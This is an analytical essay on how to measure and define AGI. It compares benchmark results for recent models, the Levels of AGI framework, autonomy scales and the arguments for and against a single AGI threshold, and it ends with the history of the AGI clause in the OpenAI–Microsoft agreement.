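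If those errors were spread at random, Astra would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). Its actual result is much higher, which means that its errors cluster in a few families. This clustering helps users who can identify and avoid the tasks that cause trouble, but it is less helpful to someone who has a new kind of task and does not know whether Astra handles it reliably.

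Leading models did better than people on single attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8%, compared with 97.8% for Astra. The comparison favours the raters, because the exam includes only seed questions that at least three out of four of them answered correctly. The human figure is for one attempt, so it does not show how consistent people are. A rater's careless slip also does not show an inability to count mugs, and a person who took more care might well get everything right.

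The selection of questions also makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd, and they kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would include many that every model gets right. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's newer models share weaknesses with its older ones, this may have given OpenAI a slight advantage, so the ranking of companies deserves less weight than the general pattern.

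Most of the models' errors on Humanity's First Exam are visual. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Visual errors account for 73% of all wrong answers, and most of them are misjudged positions, directions and paths (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Per prompt, models went wrong at least about twice as often with images as without. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, probably because a model that has misread an image cannot correct the mistake by reasoning from that misreading.

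These results put the best models near the human level on simple visual questions, but they do not show how 2026 models would do on the harder visual reasoning items in the AGI score, such as mental rotation.

### Memory across sessions and hallucination

In 2025, GPT-5 earned none of the AGI score's ten points for storing new memories. That is the latest result, but it may no longer describe the best products. A new result would depend heavily on whether graders accept notes the system saves to a file.

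ARC-AGI-3 gives indirect evidence about such notes. In the standard harness, Astra relied on its own notes to carry plans and conclusions from one request to the next, and it did far worse than when it also had its earlier reasoning. The notes were precise but lacked something useful. A game is much shorter than the 48 hours of other experience that Hendrycks and colleagues require, so an assistant that relied on notes for weeks could lose more.

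Many of the AGI score's storage items would not detect this kind of loss. They test recall of a phone number, a list of words or the gist of a story, which a text file can hold perfectly. If graders allowed notes, a system could gain most of the ten points and still be unable to resume complicated work where it left off. A better test for systems that use notes would have them learn an unfamiliar game and measure how well they play a harder level two days later.

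Newer models know more facts, but they don't necessarily hallucinate less. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests both factual recall and hallucination with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to VentureBeat. Its accuracy ranking, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra second behind Claude Fable 5.2, counts only the share of questions answered correctly. A model that answers 60% correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 40% would rank above one that answers 50% correctly, gets 2% wrong and declines the rest. Only the second would meet a limit on wrong answers like the AGI score's 5%.

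GPT-5's main models were far above that limit. A later model could meet it by knowing almost everything on the test or by admitting ignorance much more often. Admitting ignorance would help users most, but a high rank for accuracy is no evidence that a model does it.

### Sound, video and speed

Working memory for sound and video was among GPT-5's weakest areas, and the tests of newer models described so far don't show whether it has improved. Humanity's Last Exam uses text and still images, and ARC-AGI-3 uses silent, turn-based games. A system must keep track of what it has already heard or seen to remember which of several voices made a remark or to answer questions about a two-hour film, and a model that does well on a single picture may still fail at this.

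Speed has improved from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations and compare only the two models. Judging whether 40 minutes is fast by human standards would require timing people on the same tasks.

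The AGI score measures much shorter activities, such as reacting to a signal or closing browser tabs. A system can finish a long job sooner than a person and still lose these points if it pauses for several seconds before every click. Astra's efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 does not count as speed either, because the benchmark counts actions rather than seconds.

### Social cognition and metacognition

GPT-5 earned both of the AGI score's points for theory of mind, but Google DeepMind's framework defines social cognition much more broadly. A fuller test would need live partners who react to what the system does, and people would need to take it too.

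For metacognition, the best comparison with humans is still the study by Hou and colleagues, in which people's stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct better than the models' confidence did. The study covered only open-weight models, not the leading closed ones.

Humanity's First Exam makes this gap more important. A model that is right 98% of the time would be much more useful if it could identify the 2% of answers it gets wrong, and accuracy scores do not measure this ability.

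### GPT-6 Astra and other proposed tests of AGI

Two technology executives suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, which promotes AGI research, published a comparison of the model with tests that researchers have proposed. The society started from the position that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The tests require very different abilities. In Turing's Imitation Game, a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a human. In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine. Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do jobs that people are paid for, and the Wozniak Coffee Test requires it to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The psychologists' approach, which the AGI score is based on, is part of a long list that also includes Atari games, robot scientists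 and self-driving cars.

The comparison cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, and no result for Astra. AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions either. Its evidence for Astra is strongest on mathematics and unfamiliar games. Results for computer work were more mixed, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale, so the lowest does not necessarily reflect Astra's weakest ability.

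The list also includes ten varied tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed. They would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, whereas a 100% AGI score allows no failures.

Some of the older tests require a body, but the AGI score almost entirely leaves out physical abilities. Language models have made some progress on planning such tasks. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 75 on a preview benchmark of how well models understand, plan and act in the real world. The evaluators are already adding harder tasks. A robot with a good plan for making coffee still has much left to do, including finding the mugs and pouring without spilling.

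AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated its Navier–Stokes proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Generating the proof should not count toward Astra's profile, whatever it shows about AI in 2026. The same caution applies to a profile of "AI in 2026" built from the best result in each domain, because there may be no single system with all of those abilities.

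### The profile by domain

This table therefore describes the state of the art, not a single model. Where it gives a 2025 result, the verdict is based on GPT-5's performance and may be out of date.

| Domain or ability | Compared with the human standard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Clearly above | GPT-5 earned 9 of 10 points in 2025, and newer models do well on expert exams |
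| Reading and writing | Near or above | GPT-5 earned all 10 points in 2025 |
| Mathematics | Clearly above | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on research-level problems |
| Reasoning in unfamiliar games | Clearly above, if the system keeps its reasoning | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels |
| Reasoning about abstract pictures | Below, on 2025 models | GPT-5 solved 28% of matrix puzzles, people 81% |
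| Switching rules | Near, in text | Top models reached the human range in card sorting |
| Working memory for text | Near or above | GPT-5 scored 1.00 on the hard token search, people 0.97 |
| Working memory for sound and video | Below in 2025 | GPT-5 earned 0 of 2 points for sound and 1 of 4 for images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | Below in 2025 | GPT-5 earned 0 of 10 points |
| Avoiding hallucinations without search | Below in 2025 | GPT-5's main models answered at least 40% of questions wrongly, against a limit of 5% |
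| Simple visual questions | Near | The best models beat human raters on single attempts at a mixed text and image exam, but most errors involved vision |
| Hearing and speech | Mixed in 2025 | GPT-5 met the standard for transcription but earned nothing for rhythm |
| Speed | Not properly measured | GPT-6 Astra is faster than its predecessor, with no human time for comparison |
| Social cognition | Not properly measured | GPT-5 passed the theory-of-mind items, which cover a small part of the faculty |
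| Metacognition | Below for open-weight models, not properly measured for the leading ones | Stated confidence scored 0.57 for models and 0.71 for people, where 0.5 is chance |

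## The argument that AGI is a matter of degree

In 2025, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics on the AGI score and none for storing new memories. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a system was close to AGI. On the spectrum view, a yes-or-no answer would be uninformative anyway, because AGI comes in degrees along several dimensions. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

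1. General intelligence consists of several abilities.
2. A machine can be far ahead of people in some of these abilities and far behind in others.
3. No one combination of levels is privileged as the point where general intelligence begins.
4. A single line between AGI and everything else is therefore arbitrary, and researchers should report progress by degree.

Few people deny that today's AI systems are better at some tasks than others. It is less clear that matching people at everything is just one combination of abilities among many, or that a threshold for AGI must be arbitrary because it is imprecise.

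### Levels of AGI

The best-known version of the spectrum view is *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg. The paper aims to describe the path to AGI and not just its endpoint. Its levels are modeled on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for self-driving cars. It rates systems on performance (how well they do tasks compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). The examples in the table date from 2023.

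| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online crowdworkers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
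| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This standard can be much stricter than comparison with a representative sample of adults, which Burnell and colleagues later proposed.

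A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore called these systems "Emerging AGI". Krakauer misreads them as denying those systems any level of genuine AGI.

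The levels can turn a dispute about whether AGI exists into a more precise one about how good a system is. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that large language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI and Legg's own at Competent AGI. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work, at Exceptional AGI. Someone could accept all three placements and still prefer to reserve the term "AGI" for one of these levels.

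Two of the team, Legg and Allan Dafoe, returned to the subject in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". It summarizes Competent AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which omits the word "skilled" and so lowers the standard.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Legg disagreed in an interview in the *Financial Times*. He found some of the model's work impressive but doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Nobody in this exchange appears to have used the 2023 levels, although they were designed for this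 kind of disagreement.

One reason may be that Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for the levels. They also left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

They also treat systems as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), instead describes a range from agents built for one task to agents that can move between different domains. A September 2026 review, *Defining AI Agents*, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-way split and proposed five levels of generality. The criticism is fair, because a system that does 40% of human tasks well fits neither column of the table. A framework meant to replace a single dividing line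 should not draw another between narrow and general systems.

### Keeping autonomy separate

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0 a person does everything without AI. At levels 1 to 4 the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. At level 5 it is an agent that acts without supervision. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but users can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital might use a system with Expert-level ability only to check a doctor's diagnosis.

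Keeping autonomy separate from the definition of AGI is useful because the same model can be fairly safe when it answers questions and dangerous when it runs a company's payments overnight. If autonomy were part of the definition, a company could change whether its model counted as AGI by changing the model's permissions.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does make autonomy part of the definition. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. Chojecki rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, coordination with other agents and the amount of work done per dollar, and sets minimum scores for each level, some of which appear below.

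| Axis | Self-improving AI (level 2) | "Baby AGI" (level 3) | Full AGI (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Level 0 is for fixed automation and level 1 for language models that act as agents. From level 2 upward, a system must also improve itself. Chojecki measures the rate of improvement as

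*κ* = change in overall index ÷ resources spent

where the resources include computing costs and staff time. If a system's index rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while it uses $10,000 of resources, *κ* is 0.003 per $1,000. A level 2 system must keep *κ* above zero for a week in at least one field. It must also keep at least 80% of its original index for a week while testers change the websites and software it relies on, without any human repairs.

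Morris and colleagues would class a system as at least Expert AGI if it matched experts at every cognitive task, even if it only worked when asked and never changed itself. The same system would not get past level 1 on Chojecki's autonomy scale. Chojecki presents his scale as a complement to the AGI score. He says the score describes a system's cognitive endowment, while his scale describes what the system can reliably do in open-ended settings.

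The overall index has problems at both ends of the scale. It is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Levels 0 and 1 both require a score of zero for self-revision, so a simple script and a capable language-model agent both get an index of zero. The index also cannot exceed 1, so a system that reached 1 could not raise its score any further and would fail the requirement that a full AGI keep improving. Chojecki also defines a rescaled rate that is less compressed near the maximum, but he states the requirements for each level in terms of the original rate. He illustrated the scale with synthetic experiments, so it is still a proposal and does not show where real systems stand.

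### Whether one dimension would be enough

If machines' abilities were strongly correlated, separate degrees for each ability would be redundant. A strong common factor would restore a single dimension of general intelligence, much as IQ does for people, and someone could look for a natural threshold for AGI on it. Models that score well on one text benchmark do tend to score well on others, but the pattern is much weaker on psychological tasks.

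However, a common factor would not show that machines are equally capable across domains. Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, not how far they all are from people. Suppose three models take two tests on which the average person scores 50.

| | Mathematics | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 100 | 30 |

The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model is far above the average person in mathematics and far below in memory. The factor can rank the models, but it does not show that any of them has a human-like balance of abilities. Evidence of a strong machine *g* is therefore compatible with machines being ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others.

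Even if intelligence had a single dimension, it would still come in degrees. Krakauer converts his common factor into a score from 0 to 100, on which Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0, GPT-4 gets 58 and OpenAI's o1-preview gets 100. The scale runs from the weakest model in his sample to the strongest, and no point on it corresponds to a person. He suggests talking about the "Dimension of Intelligence" instead, so that different animals and machines can be competent in different areas.

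Genewein and colleagues support the idea of a continuum with a different single number, the Legg–Hutter score. It defines a system's intelligence as its weighted performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × average reward

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use it only to give their informal terms some grounding. Since the score has no built-in jump at the human level, they see no need to say exactly where AGI begins. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the new DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) also writes of a "continuum of general intelligence".

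This argument differs from the one about uneven abilities because the Legg–Hutter score treats intelligence as a single quantity that increases smoothly, whereas the spectrum view starts from the claim that there are several quantities. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may perform unevenly when tested on particular tasks. Their theoretical score is an average, so two systems that are good at entirely different things could get the same score.

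### Whether matching people at everything is special

The argument is most vulnerable in its claim that no combination of levels is privileged. Burnell and colleagues describe the 2023 framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, but they also write that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would be "a philosophical milestone". Morris and colleagues themselves say that one level, Competent AGI, best fits earlier ideas of AGI and might lead to rapid social change.

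A machine that is at least as good as a person in every domain also does at least as well on any weighted average of the domains. The choice of weights then doesn't matter, which is one reason to treat parity in every domain differently from other combinations of scores.

Parity in every domain might also be when people no longer have any cognitive advantage. Before then, a person can still add something to the machine's work, even if only in one domain. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition of superintelligence, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would qualify if it did almost as well alone as with a large group of people.

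Genewein and colleagues decided not to use this bar, partly because it might be extremely high. People who use AI to extend their own abilities could keep contributing long after machines had overtaken them individually. They also call it an oversight to think people would be obsolete at that point, since someone would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile.

The bigger problem for the objection is that humans still have an advantage at the levels used on scorecards. A machine at the median in every domain is worse than half of all people in each one. Even a machine that matched a highly proficient graduate would be worse than the best mathematicians, novelists and negotiators in their fields. Humans would lose every advantage only if a machine matched the best people at everything, which is close to superintelligence. That loss is a reason to draw a line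 at that level, but not at the human standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues or at Competent AGI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) challenges the human standard itself, arguing that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools. There is also no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources. The paper concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property.

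Researchers can answer much of this argument by specifying a scorecard's tasks, its testing conditions and the people a machine is compared with. How to combine abilities also stops mattering when the machine is ahead of those people in all of them. But other researchers could choose different people or add an eleventh domain, and a machine that had reached parity on the old scorecard might fail on the new one.

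The standard can also change as people get better education and technology. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They avoid this problem by comparing AGI with people today, and superintelligence with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010.

Parity in every domain therefore stands out from other possible thresholds once someone has chosen the domains and the people to compare against. It works best as a sufficient condition, since it would be hard to deny that a system that met it on a broad list of domains was AGI. But a system slightly below parity in one domain may still have general intelligence, so the lower boundary is as unclear as before.

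### Blurred lines and clear cases

Even if no exact point is special, it does not automatically follow that any line is arbitrary. The word "bald" has no exact cutoff, and losing one hair never seems to make the difference. But a man with no hair is bald, and a man with a full head of hair is not. Philosophers call such terms vague, meaning that they have borderline cases, though they can also have clear cases on both sides.

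"AGI" seems to be a vague term of this kind. A pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that matched the best person at every cognitive task clearly would be. The exact cutoff between them may be arbitrary, but the distinction is not. Doctors who define a fever as 38°C or higher could reasonably have picked 37.9°C, but not 30°C.

A defender of the spectrum view can accept all this and reply that the machines people argue about are borderline cases. Everyone agrees that a calculator isn't AGI, but for a system that does research-level mathematics and may forget yesterday's conversation, a yes or no answer leaves out most of what we want to know.

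AGI is also a harder case than baldness. We can usually rank men from least to most bald, even if we can't say where baldness begins. Machines with uneven abilities may have no such ranking, because which of two is closer to AGI can depend on how much weight people give to each ability.

The levels and Chojecki's framework both replace one threshold with several, which is also a problem for anyone who objects to thresholds in general. A system that moves from the 49th to the 51st percentile on most tasks rises from Emerging to Competent AGI, while one that moves from the 51st to the 89th stays at Competent. Chojecki measures planning on a continuous scale, but a system must score at least 0.90 to be a full AGI.

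Several thresholds are still better than one, because they lose less information and a mistake in placing any one of them matters less. A single threshold at the median would give systems at the 51st and 99th percentiles the same label, while the 2023 levels put them two levels apart. But this is an argument for reporting more detail, so it also favors reporting the percentiles themselves over levels. Levels are useful mainly as names for parts of the scale.

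Legg describes AGI both as a threshold and as a matter of degree. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a machine should be able to do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, and called this "the bar you need to meet". He now distinguishes three stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence comes after that.

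Under his proposed test, a system reaches the goal if it passes a large set of typical human tasks and teams of people with full access to it then search for months without finding a weak point. The search makes the test less dependent on a fixed list of tasks, though someone still has to decide how long to search and what counts as a weakness. Legg's 50% estimate also needs a threshold, because a forecast of when something will happen has to define what counts as it happening.

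These positions are compatible. The premises of the spectrum argument support the view that no boundary is sharp and uniquely correct, and that a report on a system should include its results in each domain. They do not show that all boundaries are equally arbitrary, and whether one is worth drawing depends on what people want to use it for.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes to society instead of one large change when it reaches human level. If so, no single threshold would coincide with all the changes people care about, which would favour reporting progress by degree even if "AGI" had a precise definition.

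### Two systems with the same total

Suppose a scorecard has ten equally weighted domains that do not overlap. System A scores 60% in every domain. System B scores 100% in six domains and 0% in the other four. Both score 60% overall.

Reporting by degree shows some things that a pass-or-fail test would miss. If AGI required 100% in every domain, A and B would both fail, and so would a system that scored 5% in each. The total shows that A and B are both well ahead of that system. It would also show A improving from 60% to 65% in every domain, even though A would still fail the test.

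The 60% total fully describes A, which has that score in every domain, but it doesn't match B's score in any domain. This difference matters when a task needs several abilities at once. The table assumes that a system succeeds at a task if it has the required score in every domain the task involves, and that every combination of domains is equally common.

| Domains a task involves | A, if the task requires 50% in each | A, if the task requires 80% in each | B, in either case |
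|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of tasks | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 7% |

If a task involves two domains, B has a 6 in 10 chance of handling the first and then a 5 in 9 chance of handling the second, so its chance of handling both is one in three. B falls further behind on easy work as tasks involve more domains, but A can't do any of the demanding work. Which system is more useful depends on the mix of tasks, which the 60% total doesn't reflect.

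A geometric mean does separate the two, giving A 60% and B zero. But B's zero hides its six excellent results, just as the total hid its four failures.

The 2023 levels can give even stranger results. Suppose that 60% on this scorecard means the 60th percentile of skilled adults, that 100% means better than everyone, and that each domain accounts for a tenth of all tasks. Then A is a Competent AGI, while B is superhuman at 60% of tasks and useless at the rest. If reaching a level on "most" tasks meant more than half of them, B would count as a superintelligence. If it meant 90%, B would not even be an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high, so they would presumably not call B a superintelligence, but nobody can apply their framework consistently without an exact figure.

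A full profile avoids these problems and also shows how each system could be used, with a person or on its own. A person who is good at the four domains B lacks could work with B, and together they could cover all ten to a high standard. The same person might be better than A at everything, in which case A could save them time but would not add an ability they lacked. On its own, though, A could take over many simple, varied jobs that B could not finish.

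## The argument for a dividing line

Someone can accept that AGI comes in degrees and still want to draw a line. A definitional threshold settles what the word "AGI" means. A causal threshold is a point where AI's effects on the world change sharply, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A conventional threshold is a line that people agree on because a contract, law or promise needs one, much as election law needs a voting age. Evidence for one kind of threshold is often poor evidence for another.

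### Claims that AGI has arrived

The best reason to define a threshold for AGI is that, without one, a claim that AGI has arrived cannot be wrong. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Within ten days, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company was not quite at AGI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way. Brockman, Altman and Chen could have given these different answers even if they agreed about everything Astra can do.

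Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) are more explicit in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that appeared before Astra. They argue that AGI already exists by the standard people use to judge one another, which is competence across many fields with enough depth in each. In their view, a general intelligence need not be perfect, know everything, resemble a human mind or surpass everyone. They reject the objection that models need far more training data than people, because how a system acquired an ability does not affect whether it has it. They also do not require a system to set its own goals, since one that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

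This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection. Most people would fall below the median in at least one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But "enough" breadth and depth is vague, and GPT-5's zero for storing memories is much worse than an ordinary human weakness. Defenders could answer, correctly, that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, but such a person could not do most jobs without help. Being intelligent is therefore different from matching the range of things people can do, and the word "AGI" covers both.

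Musser reports other views that depend on different definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from far less reading. Ben Goertzel says that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

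| Who | Has AGI arrived? | What the word requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, with the first large language models | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Yes, before Astra | Breadth and enough depth, as in an individual person |
| Huang and Brockman | Yes, with Astra | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Full marks in all ten domains |
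| Bach | No | Efficient learning |
| Goertzel | No | Creativity, among other things |

This dispute is mostly about what "AGI" means, since most of it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts. Chen and his co-authors could accept every domain score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 and still call it an AGI. More testing would therefore not settle the dispute, and the choice between definitions has to depend on what someone wants to use the term for.

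In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop pursuing AGI. They describe six traps, including an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they have the same goal. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and giving more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them.

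A scorecard partly avoids the first trap, because its designers have to write down what they mean. It does less to avoid the second, since nobody needs a system that can both solve calculus problems and repeat a drum rhythm. The case for dropping AGI as a research goal is therefore fairly strong, but the case for dropping the question is weaker, because several companies are trying to build AGI and other people need some way to judge their claims.

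### Whether the last missing ability unlocks the rest

A causal threshold, unlike a line drawn by definition, would exist whether or not anyone had a word for it. The usual argument for one is that a single missing ability can limit how much all the others speed up work. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person one day, and AI does nine of them 100 times faster. The project then takes 1.09 days instead of ten, because the person still needs a day for the remaining stage. If AI learns to do that stage equally fast, the project takes 0.1 days. The first nine abilities make the project about nine times faster, and the tenth makes it about another eleven times faster.

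If many kinds of work needed the same missing ability, such as memory that lasts for weeks, supplying it could have a large and sudden effect. But the jump would be smaller if anything else stayed slow. With an eleventh stage, a day's wait for a regulator's approval, the last ability would only cut the project from 2.09 days to 1.1. The missing ability also differs between jobs. A translator's work might need better hearing and an engineer's better spatial reasoning, so the jumps would come at different times and the economy as a whole would change more smoothly.

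Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will produce sudden economic effects, because businesses first have to develop products, reorganise work and learn where they can trust the technology, which typically takes decades. A company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act that day, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable.

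Recent evidence partly supports them. 虎嗅网 reports that the length of task Astra could complete alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months after it fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily. These cases show a gap between being able to do something and being useful, but they don't show that the gap will take decades to close. AI can also help with the reorganisation that slowed earlier technologies, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records.

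AI research itself is the most plausible place for a causal threshold, because better AI can speed up the work that produces better AI. Suppose that one improvement leads to a second that is *r* times as large, which leads to a third that is *r* times as large again. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. A nuclear chain reaction has a threshold of this kind, which shows that a small, smooth change in one quantity can have sharply different effects on either side of a line. The spectrum view of AGI does not rule out such a threshold. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, which may keep *r* below 1, or *r* may fall as easy discoveries run out. Naam (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

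Even if such a threshold exists, it might not be the same as the threshold for AGI. A system with superb programming skills and good scientific judgement might automate AI research while being unable to recognise a voice. Another could match an educated adult in all ten domains and add little to AI research, since most educated adults cannot improve a language model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures address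 the causal question more directly than any total over ten cognitive domains, but outsiders will have trouble checking them. METR's evaluators had a high level of access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

People sometimes need a dividing line even when the underlying change is gradual. Nobody matures overnight at 18, but a fixed voting age lets officials apply the same rule to everyone without examining each voter. An AGI threshold in a contract could work the same way if both sides could tell when an AI system had crossed it.

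OpenAI and Microsoft tried using AGI as a dividing line. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to use its technology. OpenAI's published description of its structure said that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. The description used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". The purpose was to keep such an important technology from becoming one company's property.

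The clause let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. Microsoft would then lose rights to the most valuable technology, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The two companies could also disagree about much of the definition, including which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most".

According to 虎嗅网, Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial trigger in 2023 that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A narrow system that placed advertisements could earn $100 billion, and an AGI would earn nothing if its makers gave it away.

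In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, the two companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

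The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the announcement did not identify the panel's members or the test they would apply. They would have had to choose among the same definitions that everyone else disagrees about, and a great deal of money would have depended on their choice.

虎嗅网 reports that Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it were unchanged, but in April they replaced the AGI triggers in their agreement with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was officially announcing AGI, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept for the company's mission.

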